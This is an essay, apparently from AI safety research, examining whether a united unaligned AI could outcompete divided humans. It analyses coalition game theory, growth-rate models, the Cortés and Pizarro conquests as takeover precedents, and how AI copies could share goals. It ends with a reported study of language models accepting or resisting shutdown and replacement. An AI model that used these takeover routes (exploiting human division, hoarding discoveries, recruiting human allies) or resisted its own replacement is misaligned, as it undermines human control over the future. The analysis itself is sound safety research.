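# United Unaligned AI Against Divided Humans: A Challenge to the Strategy-Stealing Assumption

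## The strategy-stealing assumption and the objection from unity

The strategy-stealing assumption is an idea in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. It concerns what would happen if some AI systems pursued other goals and competed with people for control of the future. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano stated it in a 2019 essay, starting from a simple case. Suppose unaligned AI (AI pursuing goals no human wants pursued) controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Humans might then hope to keep 99% of the influence over the long-run future, at least in expectation.

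That hope rests on a symmetry argument. If 99 groups of humans each hold 1%, as the AI does, and each gathers influence as effectively as the AI, then all hundred parties are in the same position and each should expect to end up with 1%. Jessica Taylor proved a version of this for an idealised class of games in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. The argument assumes that the groups can do as well as the AI, and Christiano named this premise the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains similar flexible influence.

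"Similarly sized" refers to resources. If the world's wealth were spread evenly, a group with the same resources as the AI would have more than eighty million members, roughly the population of Germany. The objection from unity is based on the fact that so many people will not share a single goal, while the AI may well have one. Many copies of an unaligned system, or several unaligned systems that have struck a bargain, might act as a single party, but AI systems that serve people act for people who disagree with one another.

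The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof technique in game theory. In some symmetric games, the second player cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then follow the second player's supposed winning strategy. The first player uses the strategy itself and does not wait to copy the opponent's moves. Christiano similarly imagines an aligned system using whatever procedure the unaligned system used to find its plan, and so finding an equally good plan by itself. The objection that a copied first strike would come too late to be useful therefore does not apply, although a first strike may still hurt one side more than the other.

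### Flexible influence

Flexible influence means resources or power whose holder can decide later how to use them. People need this flexibility because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI with a fixed goal, such as making paperclips, does not need it because it can plan for that goal from the start. If a human group copied that plan exactly, it would end up with paperclips too. People therefore have to adapt the AI's plan, keeping the steps that build power but leaving its final use open.

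*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* explains why leaving out the other steps matters little. Turning resources into paperclips does not add to anyone's power, so if people lose 10% of all influence to a system that uses it this way, they lose only that 10%. The dangerous strategies are those that turn 10% into a larger share, and these tend to be useful to almost anyone, whatever their goals.

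Translating an unaligned system's plan into one for an aligned system works best when the plan gathers resources. Christiano observed that an aligned system can run the same business as an unaligned one and put the money into a different bank account. The translation works less well when success depends on whose values a plan favours. He imagined a parliament with obscure rules, in which a skilled member can advance one set of values by manoeuvres that no opponent can reproduce. The opponents may have to keep the option of setting up a different parliament.

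Dealing preferentially with like-minded people fits the assumption less well. Anyone can adopt that strategy, but it works better the more common one's values are, so a majority can successfully copy it from a minority but not vice versa. One can read the unity objection as a doubt about who the majority is. Humans hold 99% of the resources in Christiano's example, but if no single human outlook has more than a tiny share of them behind it, the AI's goal could have more resources behind it than any other goal in the world.

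Christiano also had a reason for treating the contest as one over shares. The long-run outcome depends on what is physically achievable and on how much weight different preferences carry. He thinks that, extinction aside, present decisions hardly affect what is achievable, because they shift the start of space colonisation by decades while astronomical events unfold over far longer periods. Present decisions therefore matter mainly through their effect on the weights. Today agents give their preferences weight largely by controlling resources, which is where copying a strategy works best.

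### Why the assumption matters to alignment research

If the assumption holds, an aligned system only needs to be as capable as an unaligned one. People start with most of the resources, and they can keep their share by using them as well as unaligned systems use theirs. Much alignment research aims for this parity, known as competitiveness. A safety method should not make AI systems worse at acquiring influence than systems built without it.

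If the assumption fails, parity with unaligned AI is not enough. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk since the 2000s, pointed out in reply to Christiano that it would then make more sense to pursue other work, such as gaining a lead large enough to prevent unaligned AI from arising, or getting the world's governments to coordinate to prevent it.

Christiano conceded that he had no clean argument for the assumption, called it a plausible default, and listed eleven ways it could fail. The one he considers most important is that people may learn to build smart AI systems without learning to build aligned ones. Several others concern things that people value and an unaligned AI does not. For example, an AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague, and people have no equivalent threat.

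Dai later reduced this sort of failure to a small game in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Player A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and both losing at 0. Player B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same options with the odds in B's favour. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

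We can solve the game by working backwards. B would press, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth a certain 2, so A surrenders. Both players have the same kinds of move available, but B wins outright because B is indifferent between A's victory and shared ruin.

Dai argues that the symmetry argument needs a contest in which the shares always add up to the same total, which is not the case in a world with destructive wars. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that once people have almost completely solved alignment, the total is mostly fixed from the standpoint of those who care chiefly about long-run resources. Another participant said that people who invoke the assumption are usually looking for specific reasons why it fails and an estimate of how much each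 reason matters. It seems right to treat the unity objection this way, as a specific reason whose importance needs to be estimated. It is separate from the objection in Dai's game, because B can win that game without allies, copies or coordination.

### Christiano's ninth failure

The ninth item on Christiano's list is "Short-term unity and coordination", a problem he credits Dai with describing and emphasising. In Christiano's version, some agents have long-term values that are easier to discuss, represent formally or reason about, and AI systems are especially likely to be such agents.

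If an AI system that wants paperclips and another that wants staples can both state their goals exactly, they can agree on a weighted mixture of the two and put all their resources behind it. Two groups of people who want influence now and plan to decide later how to use it can't do this, because they don't yet have exact goals to combine. They have to agree on how to govern whatever they produce together, and each side has to trust that arrangement for as long as it lasts. Unaligned systems that together hold 1% of resources might therefore form one very efficient coalition, while people fail to form 99 equally efficient ones.

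Christiano noted that a large group of humans with shared and explicit values could gain the same advantage over everyone else, but he thought this was unlikely to become a major force in the world.

Dai gave a version of the objection that doesn't require compromise in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Dai noted that many industries reward scale, yet companies tend to stop growing at a certain size because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. If every worker were an AGI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, the costs that arise because workers want different things would almost disappear, and the company could grow far larger. Copies of a single AGI could fill all the posts. Dai stressed that these systems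 need no explicit utility function (a formal rule that scores every outcome), whereas Christiano's version depends on systems being able to state their values.

There are also economic reasons to expect copies. *AGIs as collectives* points out that even someone who trains only one AGI will have strong incentives to copy it many times to get more useful work done.

The versions of the objection can fail for different reasons. Systems with different goals have a real conflict of interest, and their advantage is that they can settle it easily. They lose that advantage if their values turn out to be as hard to state as human ones, or if neither can check that the other will keep the bargain. Copies with the same goal would have no conflict to settle, but this version fails if the copies turn out to have different goals, which is possible despite their common origin.

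The workers in Dai's company are aligned to one person, and they are united because they all serve that person. Dai thought some countries might see the advantage of this, nationalise their productive resources and place them all under one AGI, perhaps aligned to a supreme leader or to a small, highly coordinated group. Humans could therefore be united too, if everyone outside the leadership gave up control. A worthwhile answer to the objection must let people keep their separate values.

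### The argument in five premises

Put together, the objection is an argument with five premises:

1. Agents that act together gain much more influence than the same agents acting separately.
2. Unaligned systems can capture those gains cheaply.
3. AI systems aligned with different people inherit the disagreements of those people.
4. No procedure gives people who disagree comparable gains.
5. The resulting gap is large enough to change who shapes the future.

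If all five premises are true, the strategy-stealing assumption fails even if each human's AI system is perfectly aligned, so better alignment techniques would not fix the problem. Someone can resist the conclusion by rejecting any one of the premises, and quite different kinds of evidence bear on them.

Joint action is advantageous partly for ordinary economic reasons. Dai's examples of economies of scale include fixed costs, which a larger enterprise spreads over more output, and monopolies in different industries that merge and stop overcharging each other. But a group also bears a coordination cost, which is what it loses, compared with a single well-informed decision-maker, through conflicting interests, private information, bargaining, enforcement or communication. Private information is whatever one party knows and may gain by hiding or misreporting, such as a seller's knowledge that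 a machine is faulty or a negotiator's knowledge that they would accept less. Christiano has illustrated the coordination cost with research. If the people who produce a result and the people who could use it want different things, the producers may withhold the result to bargain with it, and they will fall behind a community that shares its results freely.

The claim that unaligned systems get the gains easily applies to both routes. The first route is unity, which means that several agents rank all outcomes the same way and so have no conflict of interest. Copies would lack unity if they held an indexical goal, one that refers to its holder. If two copies each have the goal "that I keep running", their goals are worded identically, but they want different things when there is electricity for only one of them.

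The other route is merging, which replaces agents that have different goals with one that pursues an agreed compromise. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, introduced the idea through a comparison with corporations. Two corporations can merge instead of trading, which saves the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts but adds the cost of managers whose interests differ from the owners'. He suggested that AI systems might find merging much more attractive than trading.

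Aligned AI systems will not necessarily cooperate with one another, because alignment concerns only how each system relates to its principal, the person or group on whose behalf it acts. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano defined intent alignment, the property he works on, as an AI trying to do what you want it to do. Whether two aligned assistants will cooperate depends at least in part on whether their principals want the same things. If a landlord and a tenant are in dispute over a deposit, giving each of them an aligned assistant does not end the dispute.

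Dai described another handicap in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). Many researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they let their principals correct them, change them or shut them down. Dai argued that a corrigible system seemingly could not merge with one that is not corrigible or is corrigible in a different way. He concluded that an approach to alignment can keep its systems competitive only if it preserves their ability to coordinate with other AI systems.

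The premise about procedures has to be that whatever people set up, even with the help of capable assistants, will fall well short of what a united party achieves. It cannot be that disagreement makes joint action impossible, because people who disagree already cooperate on an enormous scale through firms, contracts, courts and states. To pool their influence, they need to agree only on how to gather it and who gets what share, which is much less demanding than agreeing on its eventual use. Taylor's result reduces the demand further, since each of the 99 groups has to match only the AI's internal coordination and need not coordinate with the others.

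How much an advantage matters depends on whether it is a one-time gain or a faster rate of growth. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares influence to money. Suppose you have $100 and mistakenly give half of it to a rival firm, which then triples its money every year while you double yours. The rival's share of the total rises from 50% to 88% in five years and to 98% in ten. At the same rates, a party that starts with 1%, like the AI in Christiano's case, passes 50% in the twelfth year. If unity instead only doubled the AI's resources once, its share would go from 1% to about 2%, and people would keep almost all the influence over the future.

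Christiano did not expect the ninth failure to be a big problem. He thought its seriousness is limited by the efficiency a large coalition gains and by the quality of the arrangements available to people who want flexible influence. He thought such people already have acceptable ways to coordinate, such as lotteries, equitable division and votes on how to use shared resources. He therefore disagrees mainly with the argument's fourth premise, that people with different values have no procedure that would bring them comparable gains.

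## How much a united minority could gain over a divided majority

Jessica Taylor's theorem, on which Christiano's symmetry argument rests, gives a first estimate of how much people would lose without ways of acting together, and so of how badly they need them. In the contest it describes, a small group that coordinates perfectly gets little or nothing beyond its proportional share, as long as everyone else can form groups of the same size that coordinate just as well.

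### Taylor's theorem

In the games in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, n players compete for shares of a fixed total. Each player chooses an action, and the actions determine the shares together with X, a fact about the world that the players may not know. A game is unit-sum if no share is negative and the shares always add up to 1. It is symmetric if the players are interchangeable, so that two players who swap actions also swap shares.

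Players can form coalitions. A coalition's policy is a probability distribution over its members' combined actions, so they can coordinate while remaining unpredictable. For example, two members might agree to toss a coin and both go left on heads or both go right on tails. Someone who knows this policy still can't tell which way they will go.

Suppose that m players form a minority coalition and that the others number qm + r, where q is a whole number and the remainder r is smaller than m. Whatever policy the minority adopts, the majority can hold it to an expected share of at most 1/(q + 1). This is Taylor's Theorem 2, and the proof takes four steps:

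1. The majority divides into q blocks of m players each, with r players left over.
2. Each block draws its members' actions from the minority's own policy, independently of the minority and of the other blocks. The leftover players do whatever they like.
3. There are now q + 1 groups of m players, all drawing their actions from the same distribution. Because the game is symmetric, the minority could trade places with any block without changing anything, so all these groups have the same expected share. Call it V.
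4. The leftover players have some expected share L, which cannot be negative. Since everything adds up to 1, (q + 1)V + L = 1, and V is at most 1/(q + 1).

None of the steps depends on X, so the bound holds for any X, even if the majority knows nothing about X and the minority knows how to exploit that ignorance.

In the example from Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption*, each player can stand for 1% of the world's resources. Then m = 1, q = 99 and r = 0, and the AI can expect at most one hundredth of the total.

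When the minority is small, it matters little whether its size divides evenly into the total number of players. If the AI has 15 players out of 1,000, the other 985 form 65 blocks of 15, with ten players left over. The bound is 1/66, or about 1.52%, compared with a proportional share of 1.5%. The gap can be much larger when the minority is large. If the AI has 40 players out of 100, the other 60 can form only one block of 40, and the bound is 50%, compared with a proportional share of 40%.

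In the theorem, the majority chooses its policy knowing the minority's policy, but not which actions the minority draws from it. Christiano's version doesn't require this knowledge, because each human group works out its own plan.

Taylor noted a more awkward difference between the game and the world. In the game everyone has the same list of actions, but what a real party should do to gain resources depends on its circumstances. A port city with no copper, for example, would gain nothing by copying a mining town's plan to dig for it. She suggested treating an action as a way of turning one's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources, but admitted that it isn't obvious how to interpret another agent's behaviour this way and copy it.

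### The colour game

The bound of 1/(q + 1) can be higher than the minority's proportional share, and in some games the minority gets that much. One such game comes from the discussion of Taylor's post. Five players each choose red or blue. Those who chose the less popular colour divide the total equally, and the others get nothing. If all five choose the same colour, each gets a fifth.

Two players can team up, with one choosing red and the other blue. If the other three all choose blue, say, the only red player belongs to the pair and takes everything. If two of them choose blue and one chooses red, there are three blues and two reds, so each red player gets half, and one of them belongs to the pair. The pair secures at least half of the total with two-fifths of the players. Here m = 2, q = 1 and r = 1, so the bound is also a half, and nobody can improve on Taylor's theorem without adding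 assumptions. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games, coalitions with nearly two-thirds of the players can't get more than half.

The three do badly even when they are united, because three is an odd number. The pair can put one member on each colour, while the trio always has somebody left over, so this result doesn't show what unity is worth. In a seven-player version, a majority of four can split two and two and then gets at least two-thirds of the total, more than its proportional share. The humans in Christiano's example can form 99 groups with nobody left over, so this effect doesn't threaten them.

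The other two players can also form a pair against the leftover player by choosing different colours and agreeing to keep what they win. The leftover player then gets nothing, because whichever colour that player chooses becomes the popular one.

### How united each block has to be

A small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Taylor saw that this could be a problem, since a large coalition can't count on keeping its shared coin tosses secret. Her proof avoids the problem because members of a block need to share coin tosses only with one another. This is why 99 groups, each about as united as the AI, would be enough.

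That is still a lot to ask of people. Another game from Taylor's post shows what could happen if they fall short. Each player chooses one of k actions, and the players who chose the most popular action share the total equally, with ties going to the action listed first. Suppose there are 100 players and 1,000 actions. The AI controls ten players and has them all take the same randomly chosen action. The other 90 players are humans divided into groups, and each group also picks one action at random for all its members. These rules strongly favour unity. The AI's expected share is as follows.

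| How the 90 human players act | AI's expected share |
|---|---|
| Each chooses at random | about 99% |
| 18 groups of five | more than 90% |
| Nine groups of ten | 10% |
| One group of 90 | 0.01% |

When people choose separately, ten of them will almost never choose the same action, so the AI's action is nearly always the most popular. Organizing people into nine united groups of ten is enough to reduce the AI to its proportional share, as Theorem 2 requires. Groups of five hardly help, even though the members of each group all choose the same action.

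Game theorists who study teams make a similar distinction. According to *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021), a set of lecture notes, a team whose members can communicate freely and privately during play effectively becomes a single player. Members who can't communicate at all must choose separate strategies that together do as well as possible against the opponent's best response. In that case, a central theorem about two-player contests no longer holds in general.

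Few real contests are so all-or-nothing. A firm with half its rival's budget usually still sells something, and a country with a divided parliament still collects taxes. But the example does show that premise 1, that joint action gains much more than separate action, depends on large groups being able to use their resources much more effectively than small ones. If small groups can do nearly as well, a minority gains very little by uniting.

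### A one-time loss of efficiency

For the milder case, suppose human groups must spend some of their resources on coordination, so they turn resources into influence at a fraction e of the AI's efficiency. If e is 0.5, two dollars held by people buy as much influence as one dollar held by the AI. Suppose also that each party's final share is proportional to its effective resources. The AI has 1 unit and people have 99e, so the AI's share is 1/(1 + 99e).

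The AI's share is 1% if people use their resources at full efficiency (e = 1), as in Taylor's theorem. It rises to about 2% if e is 0.5 and to 9% if e is 0.1. The AI matches everyone else combined only if e falls to about 0.01, which means that people waste 99% of their resources.

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured e. They assume that the AI starts with 1%, that all human groups are equally inefficient, that none of them helps the AI, that the loss happens once and does not compound, and that the contest is smooth, unlike the game in which the most popular action takes everything. The result also depends heavily on the starting share. An AI that begins with 10% ends with 18% if e is 0.5, and with 53% if e is 0.1.

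The formula helps show why Christiano thought the problem is limited by how much efficiency a large coalition gains. People who can't form large groups can still form small ones, such as a firm staffed with copies of one aligned assistant. If such a firm uses its resources 80% as well as a giant united coalition would, e need not fall below 0.8, however badly people cooperate in larger groups. At e = 0.8, the AI's share is about 1.25%.

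How reassuring this is depends on returns to scale. If AGI increases them as much as Dai expects, a small united firm may do much worse per dollar than a united coalition with a hundredth of the world's resources. Even so, the firm would have to do extremely badly before the AI's share came close to half. With a one-time loss and a starting share of 1%, premise 5, the claim that the gap is large enough to change who shapes the future, looks false over most of the plausible range.

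### A lasting difference in growth

The AI can catch up if unity makes its resources grow faster than people's. Suppose people's resources grow at a steady rate and the AI's grow at a rate that is higher by g. After t years the ratio of the AI's resources to people's is exp(gt)/99, which reaches 1 when t = ln(99)/g. Since ln(99) is about 4.6, the AI needs roughly 230 years to match people's resources if its growth rate is 2 percentage points higher, and 46 years if it is 10 points higher.

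| AI's advantage in annual growth | Years until it holds 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 240 | 460 | 679 |
| 2 points | 120 | 230 | 340 |
| 5 points | 48 | 92 | 136 |
| 10 points | 24 | 46 | 68 |

This calculation is also only an illustration. It assumes continuous growth, a constant gap and people who never react. It is hard to believe that people would watch a rival's share climb for decades without reacting. In this calculation, a one-time loss of efficiency adds little to the AI's advantage. If human groups start out half as efficient and the gap is 2 points, the AI catches up after 195 years instead of 230.

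If AI speeds up the whole economy, however, it may be better to count doublings than years. To draw level, the AI must complete about 6.6 more doublings than people do, however long a doubling takes. Suppose people's resources can grow by a factor of a million before everything worth having has an owner. An AI whose growth rate is 10% higher than theirs throughout (5.5% a year against 5%, say) ends up with about 4% of the total. If its rate is a third higher, it draws level, and if its rate is 50% higher, it ends up with 91%.

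It is less clear why unity alone should produce such a gap, but one possible mechanism is secrecy. A united AI could share every discovery with all its copies and nobody else, while still learning from other people's published or stolen work. A large and varied group of people would find this hard to do, because somebody will usually leak or sell what the group knows.

A party with 1% of the world's resources has to buy chips, energy and most other things from others, and it would normally raise the money by selling products based on its discoveries. A rival that sells and reinvests will tend to outgrow one that hoards its discoveries. Investors can delay this by funding the hoarder for some years, as they already do for companies with little revenue. But an AI that sells useful products also makes its customers more productive, so some of its growth spreads to them.

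A large gap lasting a century therefore seems unlikely for an AI that starts so small. A five-year gap could still be serious if most of the growth happens in those years. Whether premise 5 is true depends much more on how much of the growth happens during the gap than on the size of any one-time gain.

### Stopping the minority instead of copying it

Christiano's argument treats people as 99 separate groups, which gives a lower bound on how well they could do. In practice they could do better by coordinating to shut down any unaligned systems. If they can cut off an AI's electricity, they don't need to counter each of its strategies.

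Taylor's Theorem 1 shows how much a majority can gain by acting together. For any number of players and any positive quantity, however small, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every majority coalition can hold the other players' combined expected payoff below that quantity. Her example is a game in which the players who choose the most popular action split the total payoff equally. A coalition of more than half of the n players picks one of the k actions at random and has all its members take it, which guarantees that this action is the most popular. An outsider chooses the same action with probability 1/k and then gets at most 2/n, because at least half of the players share the payoff. There are at most n/2 outsiders, so their combined expected payoff is at most 1/k, which approaches zero as k grows.

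The theorem covers only some games. In the colour game, a perfectly united majority of three gets less than its proportional share. The result also requires secrecy, because if the outsiders find out which action the majority has chosen, they will choose it too, and every player gets 1/n. Spying does not harm the 99 blocks of Theorem 2, but it can eliminate all of a grand coalition's additional gain.

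The majority coalition also might not form. In a game with 99 people and one AI, any 51 players can take nearly everything. Fifty-one people could shut out the other 48 and the AI, but 50 people could also join the AI against the remaining 49, and nothing in the game makes a human a better partner than the AI. In reality, people have a reason to prefer one another if they expect the AI to turn on them later or to use its winnings for things they consider worthless. But they can't unite against the AI unless they notice its aims in time, and even those who do may each hope that somebody else will take on the burden of acting.

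However, humans don't all need to cooperate to stop an AI with 1% of the resources. Ten of the 99 human groups acting together have ten times as much as the AI. So the majority fails only if nearly all the groups stay out, the AI has some advantage besides unity, or it finds enough human allies.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Large groups have sometimes failed to stop much smaller ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, discussed three cases in his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec Empire between 1519 and 1521. Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca Empire about a decade later. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had carried out his plan to capture strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

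Kokotajlo picked conquests that were close together in time and place to make luck or rare genius a less likely explanation. He concluded that a force with slightly better technology and more cunning or experience can take over a region 10,000 times its size, even when the force is outgunned, knows little about the region and is disunited.

If the conquerors quarrelled among themselves and won anyway, their victories can't support the objection from unity by showing what a minority gains from being united, though they may still show how division harms a majority.

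**Allies.** Local allies made Cortés less outnumbered than the Spanish troop figures suggest. HistoryNet puts his initial force at 553 soldiers and 110 sailors, with 16 horses, and says he never commanded more than 1,300 Spaniards. But historian Matthew Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers during the siege of the Aztec capital. About a thousand Spaniards were present at the end, so the whole besieging force must have numbered more than 100,000. Most of the attackers were Nahuas, who belonged to the same broad people as the Aztecs, and many had been Aztec subjects.

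The Spaniards' native allies had their own reasons to fight. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the city-state of Tlaxcala had held out against the Aztecs for decades. Its people and their Otomi neighbours first fought the Spaniards, then allied with them. Tlaxcala went on to supply tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, shelter and knowledge of the country. Carballo thinks the invasion would have been impossible without native allies. The Tlaxcaltecs' enemy was the Aztec Empire, and they had no reason to think of themselves as part of a native majority under attack from a foreign minority.

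The alliance was also loose. At the end of June 1521, the defenders killed over a dozen Spaniards in one battle and captured 68, roughly a tenth of the company, and tens of thousands of allied fighters went home. The fighters returned in July, when the defenders were retreating. In Restall's account, the allied peoples had different aims, left when they seemed to be losing and came back when they seemed to be winning, but still destroyed an imperial capital. This is some evidence that parties can act together effectively without a common goal, at least when they have a common enemy.

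Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and within months killed Cuitlahuac, Moctezuma's successor, according to Macmillan's textbook *The Fall of the Aztecs*. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay argued that disease was the main cause of the American conquests, pointing out that Europeans couldn't conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until much later.

Kokotajlo replied that disease cannot explain Afonso's success. He also argued that even if an epidemic reduced the Americans' strength by 90%, the conquerors still faced odds of 1,000 to 1 instead of 10,000 to 1. The critic answered that a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its power, because its chain of command also collapses. Kokotajlo accepted some of this and said he would add disease and general disruption to his explanation.

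The critic seems to be right about what epidemics do to a state. But this makes the cases more relevant to coordination, because one thing smallpox destroyed was the defenders' ability to act together. An opponent that can damage a majority's institutions can create divisions instead of waiting for them.

Historians disagree about how much weapons mattered. The Macmillan textbook denies that technology defeated the Aztecs. *Burying the White Gods*, an essay by the historian Camilla Townsend reproduced on the website Hall of Maat, says that some scholars' denials of the Europeans' superior technical ability to conquer are simply not believable. Restall has argued that neither guns nor horses were decisive, but *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review of his work in Times Higher Education, finds that argument weaker than his account of the native response.

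The disagreement matters for the strategy-stealing assumption. If a conquest depended on steel, horses and guns that only one side had, it is a precedent for a gap in capability, not for a contest between a united side and an equally capable but divided one.

Pizarro ambushed the Inca emperor Atahualpa while an army of about forty thousand men was nearby, took an enormous ransom and then executed him in 1533. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, the Spaniards again used internal conflicts to find allies on the way to Cuzco, the Inca capital. The Inca case is also less clear-cut because an empire under one ruler is united in a sense, but an enemy can disable it by capturing one man. Copies of an AI that all have the same goal wouldn't share this weakness, since any of them could carry on without the others.

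**Where conquest failed or never began.** Three successes are weak evidence of how often small forces succeed. *Myths of military revolution*, an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, argues that the military innovations usually credited with European expansion were absent from the expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. According to the article, Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution by winning local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-Western states. The New York Journal of Books' review of the political scientist J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* describes the same pattern. Small expeditions and chartered companies cultivated local allies and submitted to the Asian empires because they knew they had little chance against the armies those empires could raise.

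Afonso fits this pattern fairly well. His opponents were mainly ports and city-states, although Kokotajlo rightly notes that Malacca had far more people and a far larger army than he did. Portuguese ships also carried better artillery than their rivals in the Indian Ocean. So early modern Europeans took over places where they found willing allies or where their advantage in weapons was greatest, and elsewhere they mostly traded on others' terms. This supports the view that a majority can contain a minority without copying it, if the majority has powerful organisations. Those organisations don't have to be united, since the Ottomans, Mughals and Chinese did not act together.

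Mexico also shows how a minority can gain from an alliance long after the fighting ends. When Tenochtitlan fell, the Spaniards were far from controlling the country, and Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala looked ready to become the leading regional powers. Restall dates the end of the conquest to 1547, after another 26 years of campaigns in which native allies still outnumbered the Spaniards. Tlaxcala negotiated some autonomy for the rest of the century, but within a colonial system that Spain came to dominate.

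Carballo attributes the allies' mistake to their experience of politics. In central Mexico, a victorious city taxed its subjects but left their government, religion and trade alone. Tlaxcala expected similar treatment, but Spain was beginning to build an empire that ruled directly. A government that accepted an unaligned AI's help against a rival could make the same mistake by judging the AI's long-run aims from how earlier allies behaved.

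## What it takes for copies to share a goal

The estimates of unity's value treat the AI as one party, but it would probably run as many copies, perhaps millions. Premise 2, that unaligned systems capture the gains of joint action with little difficulty, is easiest to defend if those copies have nothing to disagree about. Being copies does not guarantee this, because "identical copies" can mean at least four things, and only one of them amounts to unity.

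### Four kinds of sameness

Copies can have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model turns input into output. A comment on *AGIs as collectives* lists nine degrees of relatedness between AI systems, from systems that match bit for bit, through systems that share weights but no memories, to systems with different architectures. All nine concern how the systems are built and where they came from, which isn't enough to establish what their goals are.

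Copies with the same weights will also behave the same way in the same situation, apart from random variation, but they are seldom in the same situation. Suppose a firm uses one copy to negotiate a purchase and the supplier uses another to negotiate the sale. Each would do what the other is doing if their jobs were swapped, but one is working for a lower price and the other for a higher one.

The remaining two kinds are having the same goal and ranking outcomes the same way. Let V(w, i) be the value that a goal gives to a complete history of the world, w, from the standpoint of copy i. Two copies have the same goal if they use the same V. They are united if V(w, 1) and V(w, 2) rank all possible histories, and gambles between them, in the same order.

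If both copies want as many paperclips as possible, V is the number of paperclips in w. This doesn't depend on i, so the copies are united. If each copy wants to keep running, V(w, i) is how long copy i runs. Copy 1 then prefers a history in which it runs for a century and copy 2 stops tomorrow to one in which the reverse happens. Copy 2 has the opposite preference, even though the copies have the same weights, behaviour and goal.

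Indexical goals can concern task performance as well as survival. Training usually scores a system on its own attempt at a task. This might produce the goal "that my attempt scores well", which would put a million copies in conflict whenever one could raise its score by lowering another's. It might instead produce the goal "that attempts at this task score well", which all the copies could pursue together. As long as each copy works alone, the two goals lead to the same behaviour, so watching the system in training wouldn't reveal which one it had.

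An indexical goal also creates no conflict among copies if "I" refers to something they all have in common. If all the copies have the same weights, and each wants its weights to survive somewhere, they agree about which histories are better.

### Shulman's superorganisms

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how copied minds might become united. The minds are emulations, software models of individual human brains that are accurate enough to do a person's work. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, in practice mostly by accepting deletion.

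The definition doesn't specify a motive. Some people think psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and they might regard being deleted and replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might see deletion as death and accept it anyway, as a soldier might die for a country.

Shulman expected economic competition to favour such groups. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards, which might multiply output severalfold. The employer could also test teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best results. If competition pushed wages down to the cost of running an emulation, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outcompete emulations that objected to deletion. Unity could therefore spread even if few emulations had it at first.

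Copies that start with the same values may not keep them, because they have different experiences. Shulman's remedy for this value drift is to replace the copies regularly. The group tests a saved emulation thoroughly to establish its loyalties, and every copy agrees to be deleted after a limited time, before its values can change much. A fresh copy of the saved emulation then takes over. He thought a government could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force this way.

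The remedy also erases what the copies have learned. A copy that has spent a month getting to know a supplier must either keep that experience, along with any effect on its values, or lose both. Shulman suggested saving a new state after a copy learns something useful, but the group would then have to test the new state's loyalties too.

In a related objection, the economist Robin Hanson argued that copies that adapt to different jobs may have no easy way to combine what they have learned in a single mind. A group that always restarts from one version would then innovate less, and its best all-rounder might be worse at each job than a specialist.

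Self-interested minds might also create united ones. Shulman argued that if A is about to become two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both, A's preferences are probably best satisfied if each copy cares about the other as much as about itself. Suppose B controls computing time worth 10 to B and 15 to C. A selfish B would keep it, but A would prefer that C have it. B would hand it over if it cared about C as much as about itself. A therefore has a reason to change its successors' values before the split, even if A is entirely selfish.

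But A has to act before it is copied. Once a selfish B exists, B has the same reason to make its own future copies care about one another, but no such reason to start caring about C. The argument also applies only to A's descendants, so it could produce rival families of copies, each united internally. If a developer starts a million instances from one file, the system has no chance to make this change first, unless it foresaw the copying during training and could influence its own values.

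### Accepting replacement by a copy

Researchers can ask language models whether they are willing to be replaced. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) to give different accounts of what "I" refers to. The models learned each account from 1,200 short question-and-answer dialogues that contained no preferences or value judgements. They then considered a proposal to shut them down, delete their parameters and give their work to either an identical deployment running elsewhere or an equally capable model from another series.

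| What "I" refers to | Regards the identical deployment as itself | Accepts replacement by it | Accepts replacement by the unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| The weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| The model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| The goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| The preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| The running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

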